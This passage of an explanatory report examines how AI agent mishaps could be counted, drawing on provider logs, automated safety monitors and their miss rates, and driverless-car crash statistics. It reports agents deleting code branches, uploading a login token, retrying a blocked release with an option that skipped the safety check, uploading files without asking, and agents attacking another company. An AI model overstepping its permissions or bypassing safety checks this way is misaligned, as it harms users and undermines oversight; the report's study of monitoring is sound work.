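A company may also store logs that it doesn't have permission to study. Anthropic's automated safety systems review retained conversations by default, but its August analysis of harm in Claude Code used only accounts whose owners had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. These people may differ from those who refuse, for example by working more often on hobby projects or public code, where a deletion does less damage.

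### What outsiders can obtain

Outside researchers mostly get what a company decides to publish, usually percentages and selected examples. Ezell and colleagues point out that no dedicated, secure system exists for sharing detailed incident data between organisations. They cite the British and American AI safety institutes' tests of OpenAI's o1 model before its release as an example of controlled access. But those tests involved access to a model rather than to incident data, and such tests can show that a model sometimes deletes the wrong folder without showing how many customers this has happened to.

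When a user sends OpenAI a complaint about a conversation, the report can include the conversation's identifier, which lets the company look up the activity log. The user has no comparable access to the company's records.

Regulators can ask for more. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, 15 US states demanded that evidence be preserved, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Such a demand can stop routine deletion, but this one followed a famous attack on another company. Regulators have no reason to ask for logs to be kept after a mishap they haven't heard of. Some official reports also stay confidential, such as those that companies make to the authorities about serious incidents under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose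 AI.

### A million tool calls

The broadest evidence from a provider's own traffic covers what agents do but includes little about what goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other businesses use to build on its models. Claude classified each call from the standing instructions and the conversation up to that point. By its estimate, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard (such as restricted permissions), 73% had a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

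That 0.8%, about 8,000 calls, measures opportunity for harm. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is usually what somebody wanted the agent to do. A mishap can also consist of reversible actions, as at PocketOS. The number of mishaps could therefore be far below the number of irreversible calls, or above it if silent wrong edits are common.

Estimating the number of irreversible mishaps from the number of irreversible calls requires knowing the chance that such a call is unwanted. If it were 1 in 10,000, there would be 0.8 irreversible mishaps per million tool calls. If it were 1 in 100, there would be 80. The study was not designed to estimate this chance and couldn't have done so, because Claude judged each call only from what came before it.

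The sample is so large that the sampling error on the 0.8% is only about 0.02 percentage points either way. Classification errors could matter much more. If Claude wrongly labelled 1 in 250 reversible calls as irreversible, about half of the 8,000 would be mistakes. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read customers' calls, but Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could. It found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is best read as an upper limit.

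They also had no reliable way to join separate API requests into sessions, so the share of sessions with an irreversible call is hard to estimate from the share of calls. If every session contains 100 tool calls and 0.8% of calls are irreversible, there are 80 irreversible calls for every 100 sessions. If no session has more than one, 80% of sessions contain an irreversible call. If they all come from sessions in which every call sends an email, only 0.8% of sessions do.

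Some of the actions were probably not real. Anthropic could not tell whether an agent's financial trades were real or simulated. The group of calls with the highest average risk involved hidden code for stealing access keys, and the company believes many of these were security tests. A customer's own software may also hold an action for human approval after it leaves the API, where Anthropic can't observe it, so an action that looks completed in the provider's log may never have happened.

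The sample has its own ascertainment bias. An agent that edits files 500 times to finish one program adds 500 calls to the pool, while an agent that sends one disastrous email adds only one. Nearly half of all calls came from software engineering. Anthropic's privacy rules also removed groups of similar actions that came from too few customers, so a dangerous use could disappear from the detailed results because it was unusual.

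### What whole sessions add

Anthropic can follow complete sessions in Claude Code because it makes the product. In a separate study, it analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, involving about 235,000 people. It can therefore measure Claude Code exposure directly, while outsiders have to infer it from web traffic and user surveys.

It can also detect when people step in. Anthropic reported in February that new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of its turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Some interruptions must have prevented mishaps, but a count of them would be a very poor count of near misses. When the researchers had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, the largest group, 32%, came from users supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users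 who already had enough help to continue on their own.

Refusals are similarly mixed. According to Anthropic, by August Claude Code users were refusing about 3% of requests for permission to take a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Many of the refused plans were probably harmless but not what the user wanted.

Session logs also cover only what happens inside the product. If an agent introduces an error into a contract and the user discovers it a month later in an email program, nothing in the log marks it as a mishap. To count it, someone would have to connect the user's complaint to a conversation that may no longer exist.

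### Harm in flagged sessions

The August article also contains a direct measurement of harm. Anthropic wanted to compare manual approval, in which the user decides on each risky action, with auto mode, in which an automated check decides. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review and that came from accounts that allowed the use of their data.

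A model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file in the user's own workspace scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that the analysts could set aside harm the user had requested.

At a severity of 7 or more, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested.

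Neither percentage is a mishap rate, because the sessions had to be flagged before they could enter the comparison. To get the rate of harm found in all sessions, one has to multiply by the share that the safety systems flagged:

**harm found per session = share of sessions flagged × share of flagged sessions with harm**

Anthropic did not publish the share flagged. The following example uses invented shares:

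| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions flagged (invented) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Serious unrequested harm found per 100,000 sessions | 6.3 | 12 |

Auto mode now looks almost twice as dangerous as manual mode. The ranking reverses if the safety systems flag auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times (6.3 / 2.4) as often as manual ones.

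Such a difference is possible. Auto mode lets agents work longer without stopping, so each session may contain more actions that could trigger a flag. If a blocked command can cause a session to be flagged, many flagged auto-mode sessions would be near misses, which would lower the 2.4% figure without making the other sessions any safer. But the automated check also stops some harmful commands before they run, which could leave less damage for the safety systems to find. We can't tell from the published figures which effect is larger.

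The comparison also misses harm in sessions that nobody flagged. A pipeline built to find dangerous behaviour may be bad at spotting a wrong number in a report, even if it is good at spotting a deleted production database. The severity scale's examples also concern companies' code and live systems, so a professor's loss of a year of lecture notes might well score below 7.

Even with a complete count, comparing harm between modes could mislead, because users choose their own mode. A careful engineer may switch to manual approval because the next task involves a live database. Manual sessions could then contain more serious harm even though the approval step made them safer. The experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence on which method stops more dangerous commands, because the testers and the automated check faced the same commands.

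The article doesn't give the number of flagged sessions, so readers can't tell how much chance might have affected the two percentages. It also doesn't give the grading model's accuracy. Still, the result shows that serious unrequested harm occurs in real Claude Code sessions under both modes, and that a provider can find it without waiting for a complaint.

### Anthropic's own incident log

Anthropic also keeps a log of misbehaviour by the agents its employees use. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, gives some examples. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database.

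Other examples the company adapted from the log show how ordinary the causes can be. An employee asked an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a task on a shared cluster. The agent looked for the closest match by name and tried to delete it, although the job might have belonged to someone else. In another case, a safety check blocked a software release, and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check.

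The log covers both attempts and completed actions, so it includes mishaps and the near misses that public databases mostly lack. The August article adds three cases in which the automated check stopped an agent inside the company. In the largest, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. If the check had failed, a leading AI company would have had an expensive mishap, and outsiders quite possibly would never have learned about it.

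A log like this still depends on somebody noticing. To test the automated check, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The check missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate for actions of this kind could reasonably be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

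The test behind the 17% miss rate could include only actions that an employee or a later review had noticed. If the check tends to overlook the same things people do, its miss rate for all unwanted actions would be higher than 17%. Garrod had the same problem with families that never saw a doctor.

Some actions never reach the check. To save time, the version Anthropic described let agents edit files inside the user's project without review, on the grounds that programmers can inspect and reverse such changes. This design is reasonable for preventing disasters, but a count of blocked actions would omit any silent wrong edits to the project's files.

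Not every blocked action is a near miss, either. Gusto, a payroll software company, had at least one block in about 10% of its auto-mode sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check is useful. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 of its own employees' tool calls, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. At that rate, false alarms alone would put a block in about 10% of sessions if each session had 26 harmless calls. Some of Gusto's blocks were probably justified, since its sessions may have been shorter and the check has improved since the test, but the 10% figure alone is not evidence of that.

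Anthropic's employees are also unusual deployers because they know how the models fail and have a log for recording failures. An accounting firm whose agent cancels the wrong job may have neither that knowledge nor a log, so it would probably report a much smaller share of failures, even if its agents make the same mistakes.

### Why publish?

All the figures in the last few sections came from Anthropic, which chose what to release. The August numbers supported a product change announced in the same article. The February study's reassuring averages fit its closing advice to policymakers not to require human approval of every action. This doesn't make either set of figures wrong. Anthropic also published its check's 17% miss rate, called it "the honest number", and warned against replacing careful human review of critical systems with the check. If it had only wanted good publicity, it could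 have led with the 5.7% miss rate on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

Providers have understandable reasons to keep conversations private. The logs contain customers' code, personal details and passwords, and a detailed account of a failure can help an attacker. Ezell and colleagues add that companies hesitate to document incidents because they are unsure what legal liability doing so creates. These reasons apply less to summary figures, such as the share of sessions flagged, the number of sessions graded and the number of entries in an internal log, which would expose no customer. But publishing them might make the company look bad, particularly if its competitors published nothing.

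OpenAI's recent disclosures show that a company can choose to reveal an incident or withhold it. Its agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki, separately from the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web relays a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about the posts for weeks and kept them hidden while they dealt with the attack. OpenAI said it had regarded the posts as an example of misalignment, not a security incident. A spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged an investigation. OpenAI had a point that no clear standard covered such a case, but it could have disclosed the posts anyway.

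On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. In one, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, to get a link it could cite. OpenAI argued that decisions about AI should rest on evidence that people outside AI companies can examine. In ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, welcomed the framework but noted that the process "remains internal and voluntary".

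OpenAI found all six cases during training or evaluation, so they add nothing to a count of customers' mishaps. Without knowing how many cases it reviewed and left out, outsiders can't tell whether the six reports are everything it found or a small selection.

### When better detection raises the count

Better monitoring can make a provider's figures look worse even if its agents behave exactly as before. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work to see which ones Anthropic's automated check would miss. Anthropic strengthened the check in response and reported that the share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Catching 93% of the same attacks instead of 88% would raise the number of blocks by about 6%. Apollo designed these attacks to be hard to catch, so the change in ordinary use could be larger or smaller.

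Blocking more dangerous actions also turns mishaps into near misses. This lowers the total for a company that publishes only completed harm but may raise it for one that publishes every dangerous attempt, so two honest companies could make the same improvement and report opposite trends.

A provider can correct for better detection by running the old and new detectors on the same sessions. Suppose the old detector finds 100 mishaps in February and 100 in March, while the new one finds 300 in the same March sessions and 330 in April. The published count has more than tripled since February, but the new detector's count rose only 10% from March to April.

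Applying the same factor of three to February assumes that the new detector would have found three times as many mishaps then too. That assumption is fairly safe for the month before the detector changed, but much less safe for the year before, when agents were doing different work. A company that deletes conversations after 30 days can't run a detector it improves in June on March's sessions, so it has to run both versions side by side for a while and keep the results. If it published both totals for the shared period, outsiders could make the correction without reading anyone's conversations.

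## How are crashes counted, and how many are missed?

Road safety researchers also work with incomplete counts of crashes, but they know roughly how many they miss. In the United States, police officers, insurers and government statisticians record crashes separately, so researchers can check one record against another. Agent mishaps have no comparable set of records. Driverless car crashes have something in common with both ordinary crashes and agent mishaps, because an AI system does the driving and the companies that run the cars have had to report crashes to the federal government since 2021.

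### From the road to the statistics

US drivers generally have to tell the police about a crash if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 in damage, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers. The damage threshold varies by state. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023), a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, lists it as $300 in Arizona and $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont. Pennsylvania's test for damage is whether a vehicle needs a tow.

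A crash can be missing from the statistics even if the driver calls the police. If the officer decides the damage is below the reporting threshold, they may not write a report. NHTSA also excludes crashes on private property that the public doesn't regularly use for transport, including parts of parking lots and driveways.

If the officer writes a report, it describes the vehicles, the people and how badly each person seemed to be hurt. Officers have no stake in the crash, so their reports are more independent than a driver's account. But they aren't doctors, and they misjudge some injuries. Among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, about 26% of those whom police marked as uninjured were injured, and 32% of those marked as incapacitated had only a minor injury. Blincoe and colleagues based these error rates on crash investigations from the 1980s, so current rates may differ.

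Two national datasets draw on police reports. The US Department of Transportation has kept a census of every road death since 1975. The total for 2024 was 39,254, according to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024*. For less serious crashes, NHTSA's Crash Report Sampling System takes a random sample of police reports and scales it up to the whole country.

NHTSA introduced this sample in 2016 to replace an older one. The states' files had contained about 11% more crashes than the old sample implied, while the new sample agrees with the states' official totals to within 1%. The national count of police-reported injuries rose 22%, from 2.25 million in 2010 to 2.74 million in 2019, but Blincoe and colleagues attribute the increase to the better sample.

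### What insurers add

Drivers report a crash to the police mainly because the law requires it. They have a stronger reason to tell their insurer, which may pay for the repair. In a national survey for NHTSA, more people had told their insurer than had told the police. These are the results for damaged vehicles whose occupants were unhurt:

| | Told the police | Did not tell the police | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
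| Told an insurer | 58.4% | 20.4% | 78.8% |
| Did not tell an insurer | 5.8% | 15.3% | 21.2% |
| Total | 64.2% | 35.8% | 100% |

About a fifth of the vehicles would therefore appear in a count based on calls to insurers but not in one based on calls to the police. The 15.3% in neither group are known only through interviews.

IIHS notes that some drivers don't report crashes because they fear a higher premium. A driver with a $500 deductible also gains nothing by claiming for a $400 repair.

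Insurers also have a denominator, since they know how many vehicles they cover and for how long. Studies of police-reported crashes usually divide by mileage instead. The Federal Highway Administration publishes yearly mileage for each urban area and type of road. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used these tables in *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study of driverless cars. They excluded freeway crashes and freeway miles because the cars did not use freeways. They could not filter by time of day because the tables don't break mileage down that way.

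### What share goes unreported?

Blincoe and colleagues estimate that police reports for 2019 missed 59.7% of crashes that only damaged property and 31.9% of crashes that injured someone. The share falls steeply as the harm gets worse:

| Outcome in 2019 | In police reports | Missing | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles damaged in crashes with no injuries | 7,773,120 | 11,515,019 | 59.7% |
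| People with minor injuries | 2,561,954 | 1,313,311 | 33.9% |
| People with moderate injuries | 310,848 | 116,271 | 27.2% |
| People with serious injuries | 132,222 | 8,945 | 6.3% |
| People with severe or critical injuries | 26,472 | 0 | 0% |
| People killed | 36,500 | 0 | 0% |

Someone is injured or killed in about 34% of police-reported crashes but only about 23% of all crashes. A study that used only police reports would therefore have ascertainment bias and overstate how dangerous a typical crash is.

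The estimates are based largely on the same national survey. In late 2009 and the first half of 2010, interviewers spoke to about 2,300 households where the respondent had been in a crash during the previous 12 months. They asked whether anyone had told the police or an insurer, what the damage was and who was hurt.

For property damage, the researchers also used insurance records, which contained many more damaged vehicles than the survey or the police sample suggested. This helps explain why the final estimate of 59.7% is much higher than the 35.8% of survey cases that nobody reported to the police. Some drivers also told the police about a crash that never became a written report.

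The survey had injury details only for the respondent, so the 2023 study multiplied the unreported injuries by 1.51 to include other people in the vehicle. Without that factor, the unreported share of injuries would be about 24% instead of 31.9%. The adjustment is reasonable, since police reports cover everyone in the vehicle, but it assumes that the other occupants' injuries were about as severe as the respondents'.

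The survey is also about 16 years old, and researchers are still using it in 2026. NHTSA commissioned it because its previous estimates relied on data from two or three decades earlier, and mobile phones, repair costs and insurance practices had changed since then.

The counts of zero for severe and critical injuries may be too low. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy in police crash reports, summarises research from countries where police data can be compared with other records of the injured. In Queensland, about two-thirds of road injuries had no matching police record. French police had recorded 37.7% of 59,714 casualties. In New Zealand, police had recorded fewer than two-thirds of the vehicle occupants admitted to hospital after a crash.

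Reporting rules differ between countries, and a misspelt name can make a reported injury look unreported. Still, hospital admission is good evidence of a real injury. A survey of 2,300 households will include very few people with critical injuries, and some of those may be too ill to answer, so it can't show that US police hear about every critical injury.

### Correcting the count

If the unreported share is known, a researcher can correct the count by dividing by the share that was reported, which is the reporting probability:

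**true count = reported count ÷ (1 − unreported share)**

US police reports covered about 2.22 million injury crashes and 4.39 million property-damage crashes in 2019:

| | Reported | Calculation | Estimated true count | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 2.22 million | 2.22 ÷ (1 − 0.319) | 3.27 million | 1.47 |
| Property-damage crashes | 4.39 million | 4.39 ÷ (1 − 0.597) | 10.9 million | 2.48 |

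The 31.9% is a share of the true total, so estimating that total requires adding about 47% to the reported count of injury crashes. Adding 31.9% instead is an easy mistake and gives only 2.93 million.

The unreported share also has to be estimated separately for each kind of crash. Police reports miss 53.2% of all crashes, but applying that average to injury crashes would give an estimate of 4.75 million, which is 45% too high. A single correction for all agent mishaps would have the same problem.

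An error in the unreported share changes the multiplier much more when few events are reported. If the unreported share of injury crashes were 24% instead of 31.9%, the multiplier would fall only from 1.47 to 1.32. But an unreported share of 97% gives a multiplier of 33, while 99% gives 100. If agent mishaps are in that range, an error of two percentage points could change the estimated total threefold.

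### The reporting gap between people and driverless cars

Companies that run driverless cars report contacts that few human drivers would mention. Until June 2025, federal rules made them report even trivial damage. Teoh and colleagues found one report of a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Waymo, which runs the largest US driverless taxi service, calculates that 41% of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed neither vehicle's speed by 1 mph or more.

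A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, counted 455 crashes of Waymo cars without a human driver from 2021 to 2024. The cars drove about 50 million miles in that time, which makes 9.1 crashes per million miles. For human drivers in the same cities, police reports gave a rate of 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive's summary of the IIHS study. The outcome depends on which crashes each side includes:

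| Waymo crashes included | Human crashes included | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reported | Police-reported | 9.1 | 4.06 | 2.2 times as high |
| All reported | Police-reported, corrected for missing crashes | 9.1 | 9.1 | No difference |
| Only those worth reporting to police | Police-reported | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

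Only the last row is a published result. In the middle row, the human rate is divided by 1 − 0.554 to correct for the 55.4% of crash-involved vehicles that police reports miss nationally.

The middle row is probably not a fair comparison. The correction is based on interviews about people's crashes over the past year, and few of them would have remembered a contact at less than 1 mph, or called it a crash. Teoh and colleagues point out that this method assumes the crashes people don't report resemble the minor ones that driverless-car companies do report.

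They instead removed trivial contacts from the driverless-car data. After merging duplicates, they had 977 incidents from all companies. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, involved a human driving or weren't really crashes, which left 736 with usable descriptions. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. Only 22% met that standard, even counting the "maybe" cases.

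This test is subjective, but some evidence suggests it worked. According to Jang, the IIHS data showed police involvement in 68% of the crashes that the team judged reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. Some error is still likely, because real drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes. A "reasonable person" may therefore report more crashes than actual drivers do, which would make Waymo look worse than it should.

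Of the reportable crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver. Collision Repair Mag reported that the human comparison group had 900,509 police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, although Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. The Austin result means very little because one would expect only about two crashes over that distance at the overall human rate.

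Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, responded that people should judge driverless cars by data over millions of miles and "not by overreactions caused by a single viral video". That would be good advice for AI agents too, but no such data exists for them.

### Injuries, leased cars and insurance claims

Waymo's own researchers focus on injuries and airbag deployments, which are harder to overlook than scratches. In 2024, Scanlon and colleagues calculated benchmark crash rates for human drivers from state police records and mileage in the areas where Waymo operates. They included only passenger vehicles and the types of road Waymo's cars used. Kusano and colleagues found that, over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, the rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% lower than the human benchmark. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues later extended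 the work to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*.

These benchmarks count crashed vehicles, not crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, although each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo car that drives 100 miles and hits somebody else's car has the same record as either person, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles.

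Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Correction for unreported human crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | 32% assumed unreported |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | None |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | None |

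Without the correction for underreporting, the human benchmark in the first result would be about 2.57 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary from place to place, so a national figure may not be accurate for the cities where it operates. It doesn't correct the other two outcomes for underreporting, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are.

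Waymo's data on serious injuries has a gap, though, because the company classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report before publication. The published percentages imply about 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 90%.

Another solution is to use data on human drivers that include minor crashes. Flannagan and colleagues, from the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech, studied leased cars that people drove for ride-hailing services in San Francisco. They estimated one crash per 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million miles. That is 16 times the police-reported rate in the IIHS study and seven times the rate for all of Waymo's reported crashes.

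Different cities and types of driving account for some of that difference, and the estimate is disputed. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises the assumptions behind it, because the two universities had studied some of the same vehicles and had to reconcile different results. It also argues that some choices made the human rate look too high. Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that has since shut down, compared its crash rate with data on human ride-hail driving in San Francisco, so a high human rate made its cars look safer.

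The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a comparison that doesn't use police reports. Jang reports that Di Lillo and colleagues instead used liability claims, which people make against whoever they think caused their loss, and adjusted the human benchmark by postcode. They also found substantial reductions for Waymo. Using claims has the advantage that Waymo and human drivers are counted in much the same way, by whether somebody outside the car wanted compensation.

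Insurance claims leave out other crashes. If a car hits a post and damages only itself, nobody else has a reason to claim. People may also be quicker to claim against a large technology company than against a neighbour, which would make Waymo's crash record look worse. Teoh and colleagues add that insurance data are less widely available to researchers than police data and may cover only certain places and periods.

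### The Standing General Order

The federal rule that generates most of the driverless-car data is NHTSA's Standing General Order. The agency issued it in 2021 to find safety defects, and researchers later used the reports to study crash rates. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, applies to a list of named companies. They must report certain crashes on public roads if the automated system was in use at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended:

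| Deadline | Automated driving systems | Driver assistance that a person must supervise |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, a trip to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck, an airbag deployment or a towed vehicle | The same, except for towed vehicles |
| The 15th of the next month | Damage above $1,000, or less if the automated car was the only vehicle or struck something | Nothing |

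A news story, customer complaint or lawsuit is enough to start a company's reporting deadline, even if the company hasn't confirmed the facts. Companies that fail to report can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The duty to report lasts for three years after the amendment was issued in April 2025.

The new $1,000 threshold changes which crashes are in the data. A company no longer has to report a crash in which another driver bumps its stationary driverless car and causes $400 of damage, but it must still report one in which its car does the bumping. Other drivers often hit these cars from behind, so the rule removes many minor crashes in which the driverless car was struck. A company's total could fall after June 2025, and the share of crashes in which its cars struck something could rise, even if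 its cars drive no differently.

Even criteria that sound objective, such as whether a car was towed, can mean something different for a driverless fleet. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did. Greater damage is unlikely to explain the difference, because the automated cars are often stationary when hit. Fleet operators also tow a car when it can't resume driving by itself, which a single broken sensor may cause.

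The companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify these descriptions and compared the results with other fields in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the damaged areas showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but Claude classified only 7 that way. The descriptions also often left out police involvement. Of 512 crashes for which the company had named a police agency on the form, Claude classified 237 with no mention of police in the description as not worth reporting to the police. A model that counts agent mishaps from companies' own summaries could easily make similar mistakes.

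NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with advanced telemetry may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. This mainly affects driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars, where a manufacturer with no data connection to the car may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts the company.

The legal duty to report covers only what a company knows. A manufacturer could lower its count by collecting less data. After the first report, the Order requires companies to pass on new information they receive, but not to investigate further. NHTSA therefore tells readers not to treat the data as representative of all crashes.

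The Order also doesn't require companies to report mileage or fleet size. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but most of its competitors publish little or none, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Jang instead compared the mix of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers had. Single-vehicle crashes' share of all crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. This comparison doesn't measure how often driverless cars crash, but it suggests that they do relatively well at avoiding single-vehicle crashes.

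### Crashes and agent mishaps compared

Crashes are easier to count than agent mishaps partly because they usually involve more than one party. If one driver doesn't report the crash, the other can still call the police or file a claim. When an agent deletes its user's files, the user may be the only person who knows. An insurer can also pay a crash claim without knowing what kind of system was steering, but a record of an agent mishap is useful only if someone establishes that an agent was involved.

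Driverless cars have some of the same advantages, but much of the reporting of their crashes depends on a federal order to named companies. Some AI laws require reports of serious incidents, and a few insurers have started to cover AI agents, but neither yet produces a count of ordinary mishaps.

| | Crashes with human drivers | Crashes with driverless cars | Agent mishaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event definition | An injury, or damage above a state threshold | Listed serious outcomes, or damage above $1,000, with exceptions for some smaller damage | No shared definition; databases disagree about near misses and reversed losses |
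| Duty to report | Drivers to the police | Named companies to NHTSA | None for most mishaps |
| Independent recorder | Police, insurers and hospitals | Police and insurers for some crashes, but companies write the federal reports | Usually none; a hosting company may log a deletion without knowing that an agent caused it |
| Reason to claim | Payment for repairs or injuries | The same for other people in the crash | Help with recovering data, but seldom a payment |
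| Denominator | Government mileage estimates and numbers of insured vehicles | Mileage from Waymo, but little from other companies | Sessions and tool calls, which providers can count but rarely publish |
| Known unreported share | About 32% of injury crashes and 60% of property-damage crashes | No comparable estimate, though probably low for injuries | Unknown |

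## Would reporting duties or insurance close the gap for agents?

Several governments now require AI companies to report certain incidents, but lawmakers wrote these rules with disasters in mind, not lost files. The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties, and California and New York have each passed a law of their own:

| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom, and how fast | Later summary |
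|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Companies that supply high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National authorities, within 15 days or sooner | None required |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay | None required |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Yearly and anonymised, from 2027 |
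| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Yearly and anonymised, from 2028 |

High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or policing, or built into regulated products such as machinery. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

### Which duties apply now?

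Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reported that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days before that date. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 in sensitive areas and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

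The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so its start date apparently hasn't changed. But the delayed sections include the test for what counts as high-risk, so the reporting duty has little to apply to yet.

The Omnibus also divides the reports between authorities. A company that makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it reports to the AI Office. If another company builds the system, the reports normally go to a national authority. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish the reports made under Articles 55 and 73, so even full compliance might not produce a European count.

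California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois has a similar law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Wei and Heim also count China and South Korea among the places with reporting rules, although China's rule mainly requires companies to report illegal content (*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 2026).

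California's first summary is due by 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review. Until then, outsiders have almost no information about the reports. Companies and the public can submit them in confidence through the state's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but the page doesn't list the number received. The reports are closed to public-records requests. Legislators and the governor can see them, but perhaps only after companies redact what they call trade secrets, as CalMatters (2025) reported.

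### A wiped database under each law

Suppose an agent deletes a small company's live database, as happened at PocketOS, and customers go without service for 30 hours before the host restores the data.

Article 73 of the AI Act would almost certainly not apply to a general coding agent, because it isn't a high-risk system. An agent that screened job applicants could fall under it, but only if the incident was serious. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

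Article 55 comes closer to requiring a report, because it applies to the model whatever the customer uses it for. The model's developer might have to report the deletion if it counted as serious harm to property. A 30-hour outage followed by full recovery probably wouldn't count. The permanent loss of a firm's only records might, but the developer would first have to learn about it, and its logs often don't show what a command did.

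The American laws leave less room for argument. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and California's list is similar:

| Critical safety incident | Why the deletion doesn't qualify |
|---|---|
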